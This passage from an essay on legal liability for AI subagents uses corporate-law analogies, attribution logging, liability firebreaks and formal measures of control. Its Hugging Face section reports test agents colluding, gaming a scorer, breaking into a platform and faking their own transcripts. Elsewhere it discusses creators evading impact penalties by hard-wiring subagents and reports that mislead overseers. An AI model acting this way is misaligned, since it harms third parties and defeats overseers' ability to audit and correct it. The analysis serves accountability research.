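Ohio's rule against holding a company liable for its sister company's acts comes from *Minno v. Pro-Fab*. James Minno, an ironworker, fell 19 feet while working for See-Ann, which had no general liability insurance. Its sister company, Pro-Fab, had insurance. The two companies shared an address, owners and officers, and did similar work. Minno sued both companies but not their shareholders.

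In 2009, the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold Pro-Fab liable for its sister company, See-Ann. It reasoned that piercing the corporate veil holds someone liable for misusing control of a company, and that a company with no ownership interest in its sister has no inherent ability to control it. See-Ann's owners might have led See-Ann to commit a wrong, but Pro-Fab could not have.

This reasoning doesn't address Berle's theory, which depends on the companies being one business, not on one controlling the other. It also assumes that control comes from shares. Terminal owned no shares in the taxi companies but dispatched their cabs every day. Minno alleged that Pro-Fab controlled the work site, but the trial court found that Pro-Fab had no control over how he did his job.

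Two subagents with the same creator are like sister companies. Under Ohio's reasoning, neither would be liable for what the other did unless it gave the other orders. The creator could still be liable for both.

The Supreme Court of Texas rejected the theory itself in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Invs. (USA) Corp* (2008), where a seller and a supplier of an allegedly defective butane lighter sought indemnity from the American company that had imported it. The court held that running one business together is not enough to make companies liable for each other's debts, and it saw nothing abusive in sharing names, offices, employees or finances. A plaintiff must also show an abuse such as fraud, crime, evasion of an existing obligation or circumvention of a statute, not just that a judge or juror finds the situation unfair.

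Lawyers disagree about how much of enterprise liability the decision left in place. Patterson reads it as keeping the theory but requiring proof of abuse, while the Pennsylvania court in *Mortimer* read it as rejecting the theory. The practical difference is small, because a plaintiff who can prove abuse often also has an ordinary veil-piercing claim.

South Carolina's lower courts had used a version with no such requirement. They would "amalgamate" companies whose activities had become hard to tell apart, based on such things as shared addresses, phone numbers, board members and letterhead. The state's Supreme Court changed the rule in *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants* (2018). Kyle Pertuis had managed three restaurants for Mark and Larkin Hammond, who put each one in a separate company, and he held a minority stake in all three companies. After they parted, the trial court combined the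 companies and ordered the Hammonds to buy Pertuis out.

The Hammonds pointed out that combining companies means combining their losses too. Pertuis's expert valued two of the companies at $507,000 and $1,376,000 and the third at zero, although the third had negative equity of $410,271. The three were worth $1,883,000 when valued separately, because a shareholder in a failed company can't lose more than the shares are worth, but they would have been worth only $1,472,729 as one business.

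A rule that pools the effects of subagents has the same problem. If one subagent deletes a customer's accounts and another recovers somebody else's, the benefit could offset the harm in the total. The designer can prevent this by counting each harm separately before adding the harms together.

The South Carolina Supreme Court refused to treat the restaurants as one entity. They had the same officers and directors, but did not share employees, bank accounts, loans or contracts with outsiders. According to the National Law Review's *Update on Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2019), all five judges agreed to formally recognize the "single business enterprise theory", which made it harder to treat sister companies as one. A plaintiff now has to show intertwined operations and bad faith, abuse, fraud, wrongdoing or injustice resulting from blurring the legal distinctions between the companies.

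Two later appeals show the importance of that second requirement. In *Walbeck*, the companies were intertwined, but the court refused to join them because it found no bad faith. In *Stoneledge*, a dispute over badly built homes, the companies shared profits, offices and email addresses, and the court joined them. It relied partly on the fact that one person should have known about the defects (constructive knowledge). Patterson finds it unclear which evidence proved the wrong. *Amalgamation Does Not Include Individuals* (Spruill, 2021) reports that the state's Supreme Court later gave further guidance in *Stoneledge*. As the title indicates, the theory joins companies to each other and not to the people behind them.

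### Whose profits enter the total

The dispute in *Dewberry* was over whose profits to count, not who had done wrong. Dewberry Engineers owned the trademark "Dewberry" for real-estate services. Dewberry Group, an unrelated property business owned by John Dewberry, agreed in 2007 to limit its use of the name and later broke the agreement.

The Group provided services to about 30 affiliates, which John Dewberry also owned. Each affiliate owned a commercial property and had no employees. The affiliates kept the rent and made tens of millions of dollars in profit. The Group charged them apparently below-market fees, reported losses for decades and survived on cash from John Dewberry.

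Under federal trademark law, a successful plaintiff can recover the "defendant's profits", and the Group reported none. The trial judge thought the whole enterprise would escape the consequences of deliberate infringement if the court looked only at the Group's books. The judge therefore treated the companies as one and added up the affiliates' profits, and an appeal court upheld the resulting award of nearly $43 million.

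In *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously vacated the award. Dewberry Group was the only defendant, because Dewberry Engineers had chosen not to sue the affiliates and had never tried to pierce the corporate veil. Justice Kagan accepted that companies might use corporate formalities to shield infringement from any penalty, but said that this did not permit a court to count other companies' profits as the defendant's. She added that the affiliates' profits could not all have been Dewberry Group's own gain, since the affiliates owned the buildings.

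Justice Sotomayor agreed but suggested two ways to find the Group's true gain without merging the companies. A court could ask what the Group would have earned if it had charged its affiliates a market price. It could also treat John Dewberry's cash payments as indirect compensation for the Group's services.

Suppose the services cost the Group $5 million a year to provide and would sell for $7 million on the open market, but the Group charges $4 million and so records a $1 million loss. If the affiliates earn $20 million, treating all the companies as one gives a combined profit of $19 million. Repricing the services at $7 million instead gives the Group a profit of $2 million. If John Dewberry pays the Group the missing $3 million, counting his payment as income also gives a profit of $2 million. A court that both repriced the services and counted his payment would count the $3 million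 twice.

The Court did not decide whether lower courts could use such methods or whether the Engineers could still try to pierce the veil. Its ruling also depended on the wording of one statute, so it doesn't prevent a plaintiff from suing the affiliates directly.

A designer has a similar choice between merging a creator with its subagents and correcting the creator's own account. Suppose the first system in the cloud case would have deleted three machines if it had done the work itself, but its subagent deletes five. Merging them counts all five deletions against the creator. A correction based on what the creator would have done counts only three, so the creator has no reason to avoid careless subagents. The designer may also find it hard to estimate what the creator would have done, because there is no equivalent of a market price to compare with.

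### One undertaking in EU competition law

European competition law starts much closer to Berle's position. It applies to an "undertaking", meaning any unit engaged in economic activity, even one made up of several companies. A parent and its subsidiary belong to the same undertaking if the parent exercises decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaves in the market.

In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the European Court of Justice confirmed that a parent company owning all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it. The case concerned a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive. The European Commission did not have to prove that Akzo Nobel had known about the cartel or told its subsidiaries to join it. Akzo Nobel could have escaped liability by showing that its subsidiaries decided their own conduct in the market, but it failed to do so,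 and other parent companies have rarely succeeded.

In *Garrett*, by contrast, the railway owned all of the foundry's stock, but the plaintiff still had to prove that the railway ran the foundry. The European presumption places the burden on the party most likely to have the records. That could help with subagents, because the creator may have the only record of the instructions it gave them. A presumption of control would also give the creator a reason to keep that record, in case it wanted to rebut the presumption.

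Treating companies as one undertaking can also make the fine much larger, because the Commission can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its annual turnover. If a subsidiary has a turnover of €50 million and the group has €5 billion, the maximum fine rises from €5 million to €500 million.

A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement. The Commission fined the truck maker Daimler for taking part in a cartel, and Sumal, a Spanish firm that had bought two trucks, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for damages. In *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a victim can sue a subsidiary that forms an economic unit with the parent, provided there is a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement. A subsidiary that sells the trucks covered by the cartel can meet this requirement, but one in an unrelated business can't, even if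 the parent wholly owns it.

A similar requirement would help decide which subagents belong together. In the cloud case, it would group the subagent that lists the firm's machines with the one that deletes them, if the second works from the first's list. It would leave out a subagent that the same creator launched to draft the manager's emails.

The table compares these forms of enterprise liability with the instrumentality test for veil piercing and with alter ego.

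| Doctrine | Control required | Purpose or wrong required | Direction of liability | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing (instrumentality test) | Complete domination of the transaction | Fraud, breach of a legal duty, or a dishonest and unjust act | Up from company to owner | Separate |
| Alter ego | Unity of interest and ownership | An inequitable result | Up from company to owner | Separate |
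| Enterprise liability (Berle) | Companies run as one business | None | Across the business | Follows the actual business |
| Enterprise liability (Pennsylvania) | Unity of interest and ownership | Fraud or injustice | Up to the common owner, then down to the sister | Separate |
| Enterprise liability (South Carolina) | Intertwined operations | Bad faith, abuse, fraud, wrongdoing or injustice from the blurring | Across to sister companies | Separate |
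| Single economic unit (EU competition law) | Decisive influence | A breach of competition law, but no misuse of a company | Up to the parent, or down to a subsidiary whose business is linked to the breach | One unit at full ownership, unless rebutted |

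## Tracing the acts of AI-deployed agents to a person

Veil piercing and enterprise liability both start with a company that owes a debt. An AI subagent is not a legal person and can't owe a debt, so there is no corporate veil for a court to pierce. Combining the subagent with its creator also adds nobody who could pay. A court first has to find a person or company that could be the debtor.

Mukherjee and Chang cite work showing that existing business law lets an algorithm control a limited liability company in practice. If a subagent ran such a company, a creditor could sue the company and then try to pierce its veil to reach the owner. Some lawyers would go further and make the AI itself a legal person. Under one proposal, it would have to carry insurance, and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. The European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic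 persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Critics warned that an AI person might own nothing and that developers could use it to deflect blame. Subagents make these worries more serious because a creator can launch a hundred of them in a minute.

### Employees, appointed agents and tools

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. An AI system can't be an employee or commit a legal wrong, so in the cloud case the rule applies only to the manager. The firm is liable if the manager carelessly let the first system delete machines without checking for backups. If the manager took reasonable care, the customer can't recover anything under this rule, however badly the subagents behaved.

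American agency law has a rule about subagents, but it uses the word only for persons. Section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for someone else, the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. For example, an auction house asked to sell a painting might, with the owner's permission, appoint a local dealer to show it to buyers. If the dealer carelessly damages the painting, the auction house is responsible to the owner.

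By analogy, the first system in the cloud case would be responsible to the firm for what the fourth system deleted, but it could not compensate the firm because software has no money. The requirement of authority is more useful because a court must ask whether the manager had let the first system launch others, and with what permissions.

The rule can't apply directly, however. As Mukherjee and Chang point out, legal agency requires two persons who consent to it, and an agent owes its principal duties of loyalty. The Restatement's commentary instead treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. On this view, it makes no legal difference whether the first system wrote a thirty-day script or gave the thirty-day rule to a language model. But people are not automatically liable for everything their tools do, so the customer would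 usually still have to show that somebody was careless.

Under criminal law's innocent-agent doctrine, someone who wilfully causes a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it personally. An example is sending a child to spend forged banknotes. Mukherjee and Chang call AI "the quintessential" innocent agent because it can carry out a crime but can't have a guilty mind. Adding more subagents would not protect a user who wanted the crime to happen. The doctrine doesn't apply to the manager in the cloud case, who never wanted to destroy anything.

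California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. The firm in the cloud case therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the fourth system made its own decision, but it could argue that no reasonable manager would have expected a request about costs to end in the loss of a customer's accounts.

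These rules mostly concern whoever gave the AI its orders. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals". An AI agent working for a user also works under its developer's influence. In the cloud case, the manager chose the goal, but the developer shaped how readily the first system launches others and whether it asks before deleting something. The developer gave no order that day, so a court that looked only for who gave the instructions would overlook the developer's role.

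### CreatorBot and its ScraperBots

Mukherjee and Chang discuss a case in which the developer matters more than the user. A user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches several ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material.

The copyright owners have trouble suing anyone. Direct infringement requires a deliberate act of copying, and the user only asked for a report. Contributory infringement requires knowledge of specific infringements, or wilful blindness to them, and the user had neither. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the copying, which the user may not have known about. The developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

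Mukherjee and Chang's solution is the Operational Agency Graph, a diagram of who influenced whom. Its nodes are people, legal entities such as companies, and AI agents, though an AI agent can never be liable. Arrows show the direction of influence. Each arrow is labeled with the type of influence, such as a prompt or a design choice, and weighted by how much that influence matters for liability.

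Three kinds of evidence determine the weights. Evidence about goals, such as the reward function a developer wrote, serves as a proxy for intent. Evidence of foresight includes test reports and any warnings in the AI's own logs. Evidence about safeguards shows whether someone took reasonable care. The table shows how all three kinds apply to the three links in the example, for two versions of the user.

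| Link | Goal | Foresight | Safeguards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to CreatorBot | Rewarded fast data collection and made legal checks secondary | Testers and CreatorBot's logs warned of infringement | Used an easily evaded blocklist and let CreatorBot launch ScraperBots without approval | Heavy |
| Ordinary user to CreatorBot | Wanted a market report | Had no notice of the ScraperBots | Used the system as intended | Light |
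| Deliberate user to CreatorBot | Wanted a competitor's private research | Knew how aggressively CreatorBot gathers data | Told it to bypass access restrictions | Heavy |
| CreatorBot to ScraperBots | Followed from the developer's and user's choices | Followed from those choices | Followed from those choices | None |

The last link in the chain does not count in assigning responsibility because its purpose is to connect the copying to human choices. Launching the ScraperBots was a predictable result of how the developer built CreatorBot, so the launch does not break the chain of responsibility. If the user deliberately asked for the infringement, the user may replace the developer as the legal cause, although the developer could still be partly liable for building something so easy to misuse.

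For safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang borrow a formula that Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that checking for backups in the cloud case would have cost $200, that there was a 2% chance of destroying the only copy of a customer's data, and that the loss would be $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the check was careless. A precaution could also be a ban on launching certain kinds of subagent.

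The AI's own predictions can supply $P$ and $L$. If the AI logged a warning about a risk, its developer can't claim that nobody could have known. This might tempt developers to build systems that log fewer warnings. Mukherjee and Chang partly guard against that by also counting whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, but that is harder for a plaintiff to prove than the contents of a log.

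### Are the weights measurements?

The main objection to the graph is that its weights are judgments, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. They weight each link as heavy, moderate or light, though they would accept a scale of one to five, and they leave the choice of weight to the judge or jury. One internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, and a long series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons might justify a heavy one. They give no rule for combining strong evidence of foresight with weak evidence about goals, and no way to turn a heavy and a light link into shares of the damages.

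They reply that courts already make such judgments, for instance when they set punitive damages. That is a good answer for a court, which has months to hear witnesses and only one case to decide, but it is less helpful to a designer who needs a number to subtract from an AI system's reward. Causal measures of responsibility do produce numbers, but they leave out purpose, and their results also depend on choices about what to include in the causal model.

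The CreatorBot example assumes damning evidence on all three points, so it also doesn't test how far two judges would agree. A harder example would have a developer that tested carefully and found a small risk, and a user who half suspected what the system was doing.

Leaving the link between the AI systems unweighted also discards information a designer would want. In the cloud case, one version of the first system might tell its subagent to delete anything idle for thirty days, while another might tell it to list idle machines and wait. A court deciding who should pay can treat both versions as products of the same developer, but a designer training the first system needs to penalize only the instruction to delete.

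### Can anyone reconstruct the chain?

Any attribution rule depends on records of who launched or instructed whom. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical gap in these records. Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses a third party's software to request data from an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log includes B's request but not A's assignment, so B appears to have acted alone.

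They propose two measures of how much of the chain survives. For each relevant action $s$ in a set $S$, let $\rho(s)$ be the true chain of responsibility, starting with whoever carried out the action and ending with the person or organization that originally requested the work. Let $\hat\rho(s)$ be the part that an auditor can recover, working back from the action without a gap. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions with a fully recovered chain, and attribution chain depth is the average length recovered:

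$$\text{AC} = \frac{\big|\{s \in S : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}\big|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{ACD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} |\hat\rho(s)|.$$

In the cloud case, the chain has three links: the fourth system, the first system and the manager. Suppose the fourth system deletes ten machines, and the log records all three links for six deletions but only the fourth system for the other four. Completeness is then 0.6 and depth is $(6 \times 3 + 4 \times 1)/10 = 2.2$.

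Completeness matters more than depth for liability. An auditor who recovers nine links of every ten-link chain gets a depth of 9 but a completeness of 0. The auditor works back from the action, so the missing link is always the one farthest from it, which would identify the person who could pay.

Even a complete chain may not show whether anyone broke a rule. If a human must approve deletions but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell from its other details whether the fourth system complied. The auditor also has to know that nobody altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against alteration from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that only allow additions, logs whose entries are mathematically linked so that changes can be detected, and digitally signed records that an outsider can check.

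Keeping good records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks and signs a record of each tool call before the call happens. The program added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but it recorded only the immediate agent and its session, not the full chain of delegation above that agent.

Another of their tools, for use when logs are missing, hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes so that an auditor can tell the agents' contributions apart. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The tool recovers who wrote each passage and the order of the passages, but not who instructed whom, so a creator that gives instructions but writes none of the final text could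 go undetected.

### Liability firebreaks

Better records help establish responsibility after harm has occurred. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also tries to settle responsibility before an agent acts. Where agents work under contracts, liability would pass up the chain one contract at a time. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, but it can then claim from C.

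In a long chain, the user at the top can't be expected to check a subagent many steps down. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. Irreversible tasks need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones.

Deleting a machine is irreversible, so the cloud case is a natural place for one. Before telling the fourth system to delete anything, the first would have to accept liability for the result or ask the manager. A manager who read "delete every machine with no traffic for thirty days" might have remembered the customer's accounts.

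An AI system's promise to assume liability has value only if a person, company or insurer backs it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a bond before starting work, which would give an injured party something to claim. Someone would still have to decide how large the bond should be, because a $500 bond, for example, would not cover the cost of replacing a firm's lost accounts.

If the first system stopped to ask about every launch and deletion, the manager would soon approve requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents interrupt people only when a task is important or its outcome uncertain, and they warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control is there only to take the blame. Mukherjee and Chang describe a case that raises this concern. After a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018,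 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. It is easy to trace an act to the nearest human, but that person's decisions may not have mattered most.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

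Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

No single chain of command explains the attack. One agent became an important coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on, but these hundreds were only about 10% of the assignments sent on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received assignments leading back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

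OpenAI had launched all the agents that the coordinator recruited, so they were the coordinator's delegates and not its subagents. A penalty for launching subagents wouldn't have applied to the coordinator, and neither would a rule that penalized creators for their subagents' acts. Liability firebreaks would have had little effect unless they also covered the message board, because the agents handed out work through a channel that OpenAI didn't know it had to control.

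The responsible company is much easier to identify than the responsible decision. OpenAI built the models, chose the tasks and ran the test environment, so almost every link in an Operational Agency Graph would lead back to it. But the graph would not show how much weight to give the impossible tasks, the failed isolation or the training that made one of the models unusually persistent, each of which may have been harmless without the others.

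Mukherjee and Chang anticipate a harder case in which agents belonging to thousands of people meet on a shared platform and learn harmful strategies from one another. They concede that there may be no one person whose choices explain the harm. They would add the platform's operator and links for the community's influence to the graph, but these links would be even harder to weigh than those in the CreatorBot example.

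Even if the agents were employees, it would be debatable whether OpenAI was liable for their acts as their employer. An employer is generally not liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, which would help OpenAI argue that it was not liable. But the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had told them to take.

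The records are also missing some of the agents' communication. The agents researched how to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained faked passages, all on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. This evidence is probably good enough to establish that hundreds of agents took part, but it would be a weak basis for dividing responsibility among them.

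### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without having to divide responsibility this way. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about their safety. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, meaning roughly that its conduct endangers the public. He asks a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones.

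These claims concern OpenAI's own conduct rather than that of its agents. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Bestfoods* between what a parent company does itself and what its subsidiary does. The state must show that OpenAI should have acted differently, but not which agent gave which order. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given poor security practices. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

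OpenAI's reply could help either side. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But OpenAI could also have foreseen a problem that every lab has identified. Foreseeability would matter just as much if Hugging Face itself sued for damages in California. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents had acted autonomously, but OpenAI could still argue that it couldn't have expected hundreds of them to cooperate.

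Evidence about training could help answer that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. A full investigation could take weeks or months. If it found that OpenAI had rewarded agents for cheating in earlier tests and had seen them do it, the company's responsibility would be based on a decision people made before any agent posted a message. If the behaviour appeared only once 1,200 agents could talk to each other, the failure to isolate them would matter more.

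## A formal test of control

Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack may depend on how OpenAI trained its agents or on how it supervised them while they ran. A test of control must specify whether both kinds of decision count as control.

Courts describe a dominated company as having "no separate mind, will or existence". One way to quantify this is to measure how much a subagent's behaviour depends on its creator's choices. The measures below are constructed from the legal tests and Armstrong's examples. They are not established results, and courts do not use them.

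### Control at run time and at creation

Suppose the creator installs a program $p$ and can later send a command $c$, where silence, written $\varnothing$, also counts as a command. Together they determine a probability distribution over what the subagent does, $P(\cdot \mid p, c)$. The distance between two such distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event $E$:

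$$D(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

If a subagent deletes a machine with probability 0.9 after one command and 0.2 after another, and otherwise waits, the distance is 0.7.

Run-time control is the largest distance the creator can produce by changing its command while the program stays fixed:

$$K_{\text{run}} = \max_{c,\,c'} D\big(P(\cdot \mid p, c),\, P(\cdot \mid p, c')\big).$$

Design-time control is the largest distance the creator could have produced by installing a different program and then staying silent:

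$$K_{\text{design}} = \max_{p,\,p'} D\big(P(\cdot \mid p, \varnothing),\, P(\cdot \mid p', \varnothing)\big).$$

Both range from 0 to 1. The table shows their values for the next move of four objects directly above the red button in Armstrong's grid. It also shows the creator's penalty for gaining power under the inaction baseline.

| Object | Run-time control | Design-time control | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
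| Robot that obeys orders | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Robot hard-wired to walk past | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boulder that the creator set rolling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boulder that was already rolling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The creator's penalty and its run-time control both depend on what it could still bring about. The creator of the hard-wired robot escapes the penalty by giving up command, and a test based on run-time control alone would clear that creator for the same reason. To catch this case, the test must also cover the moment of creation.

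*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* raised the question of how a hard-wired robot differs from a boulder. On these measures, they don't differ if the creator launched both and could have sent either elsewhere. The important difference is between a boulder the creator pushed and one it found already rolling. Unlike the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the test therefore doesn't require deciding whether the object is an agent.

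Design-time control also distinguishes subagents from delegates. The coordinator in the Hugging Face attack had no design-time control over the agents it recruited, because OpenAI had built and launched them. The coordinator had run-time control over those that would have acted differently if given different assignments.

### Control over a particular outcome

A creator that can only tell its subagent to write reports in French instead of English has a run-time control of 1, because the two commands produce completely different reports. That says nothing about who controls what the subagent deletes. The remedy is to choose the event in advance:

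$$K_{\text{run}}^{E} = \max_{c,\,c'} \big| P(E \mid p, c) - P(E \mid p, c') \big|.$$

In the cloud case, $E$ would be the deletion of the customer's machine. If the fourth system would have deleted it regardless of the first system's output, the first system's run-time control over the deletion is 0.

American courts narrow the question similarly. In *Harrelson v. Soles*, a North Carolina court required complete domination "in respect to the transaction attacked". But the state's Supreme Court had already relaxed this requirement in *Glenn v. Wagner* in 1985. According to Lexplug's summary of that case, B-Bom owned a motel and leased it to an affiliate, D & S, which wrongfully evicted the plaintiffs and had no assets left to pay them. D & S had little capital and no by-laws, and the lease was its only business. The two companies had signed the lease before D & S was formally incorporated.

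The court held that the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that B-Bom controlled the eviction itself, because D & S had been a mere shell from the start. This comes close to counting design-time control, because B-Bom had set D & S's purpose before D & S existed, much as a creator programs a subagent before launching it.

The event also needs a time limit. Armstrong's slow subagent takes exactly eight turns to reach the red button after an order, so the creator's run-time control over whether it gets there is 0 if the limit is seven turns and 1 if the limit is eight.

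### Power that the creator never uses

These formulas measure potential control. Exercised control compares what the creator did with what would have happened if it had stayed silent. If $c^*$ is the command it actually sent, exercised run-time control over $E$ is

$$\big| P(E \mid p, c^*) - P(E \mid p, \varnothing) \big|,$$

which can't exceed potential control. A creator that could have stopped a deletion but sent no message has a potential control of 1 and an exercised control of 0. The railway in *Garrett* was in a similar position and avoided liability.

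This distinction matters less at creation, because a creator can't launch a subagent without giving it some program. An investigator can measure exercised design-time control by comparing the effect of installing that program with the effect of launching no subagent. If the fourth system's instructions made the deletion certain and nothing else would have caused it, the first system's exercised design-time control was 1, even if it never sent another message.

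A high score for the creator doesn't rule out a high score for someone else. In the cloud case, the manager and the developer could also have prevented the deletion. In *Lowendahl*, the New York Court of Appeals accepted that the defendants had a powerful influence but found the company independent of them. A formal version of complete domination would therefore also need to measure how much control other people had.

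### The accounting test

Accountants already use a written test of control that is close to a formula. IFRS 10, an international accounting standard, determines when an investor must include another company's assets and debts in its own accounts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), which adopted the standard for the European Union, an investor controls a company if and only if it meets three conditions:

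$$\text{Control} = \text{Power} \wedge \text{Returns} \wedge \text{Link}.$$

Power means existing rights that give the investor the current ability to direct the activities that most affect the company's returns. The returns condition requires the investor's own gains or losses to depend on the company's performance. The link condition requires the investor to be able to use its power to affect those gains or losses. In the cloud case, the first system would meet all three conditions if it could redirect the fourth and its reward depended on the savings from the fourth's deletion of machines.

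In one of the standard's examples, an investor has 40% of the votes and a contractual right to appoint and remove the managers, which gives it power even if it never uses that right. But the holder must be able to exercise a right in practice and in time for the decision. A majority shareholder who needs 30 days to call a meeting still has power if nobody can change the company's policies sooner. By the same reasoning, a creator has no power over a deletion by its subagent if the deletion takes a second and the creator's stop command takes a minute to arrive.

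A right may also fail to count if its holder can't get the information needed to use it, which could be true of a creator that sees only a summary of its subagent's work. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of AI shutdown, adds that a person is in control only if the AI follows instructions fully and doesn't improperly influence the decision to give them. The formula gives a run-time control of 1 for a subagent that would obey a stop command but whose reports mislead the creator into never sending one. This overstates the creator's control unless the investigator excludes commands that the creator had no real chance to send.

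IFRS 10 treats decision-making rights that an investor delegates to an agent as the investor's own. If a single party can remove a decision maker without giving a reason, that decision maker is an agent and does not have control. The manager can switch off the first system at any time, so by analogy the firm, not the first system, would control the fourth system. The rule is useful for deciding who should pay, but a designer who wants to penalize the first system would have to drop it.

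### Entities on autopilot

Accountants have also dealt with entities that resemble the hard-wired robot. Banks and other firms set up special-purpose entities, for example to hold a pool of loans, and often decide in advance nearly everything the entity will do.

Under IFRS 10, power over an entity depends on who can make the decisions that remain. If an entity only collects payments until a borrower defaults, whoever decides what to do after a default has power over the entity, even if no borrower has defaulted yet. Similarly, a creator would keep power over a subagent that follows a fixed program but asks its creator for instructions when something goes wrong. Helping to design an entity is not enough by itself to give someone power over it, so if the program covers every situation, it is hard to see who could have power under this test.

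An earlier rule, SIC-12, treated an "autopilot" as a sign of control. It applied from 1999 until IFRS 10 replaced it in 2013, according to IAS Plus' *SIC-12 — Consolidation*. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 BC*, which sets out the reasons for the current standard, quotes the argument behind the old rule. Under that argument, whoever fixed the entity's activities for their own benefit had exercised control when they formed it, and that control "is being perpetuated". This is very close to design-time control.

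The old rule didn't settle every case. IAS Plus' *IAS 27 — Relinquishment of control* reports that in 2006 the committee that interprets the standards considered an entity whose creator had predetermined every ongoing decision and then transferred most of the equity to a third party. The committee declined to give a general answer and left such cases to accountants' judgement.

IFRS 10 does not treat designing an entity as sufficient for control, because several parties often negotiate the design and someone who helps to set the entity up may have no further involvement or benefit. Neither reason applies to the creator in the grid, which designs its subagent alone and collects the reward when the subagent presses the blue button. Accountants also want to know who controls an entity's assets now, whereas whoever designs the creator wants to influence what it does before it launches the subagent.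 The creator's designer therefore has a better reason than an accountant to count control exercised through design.

Some accountants foresaw the evasion that Armstrong later described for AI. The IASCF's *ED 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2008), an earlier draft of the standard, records a concern that firms could hide their power over an entity by predetermining its policies or dividing decisions among several parties.

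The draft also distinguishes limiting what an entity may do from predetermining what it will do. An entity that may buy only AA-rated mortgages still chooses which ones to buy, but it has no choice when a rule requires it to take a specified action against any borrower more than 60 days in arrears. In the cloud case, "touch only idle machines" would be a limit, while "delete every machine with no traffic for thirty days" would predetermine the result. Potential design-time control is 1 in both cases, because the creator could have installed either instruction. If the limited subagent would have deleted the customer's machine with probability 0.1, the creator's exercised design-time control is 0.1 for the limit and 1 for the thirty-day rule.

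### The manufacturer's control

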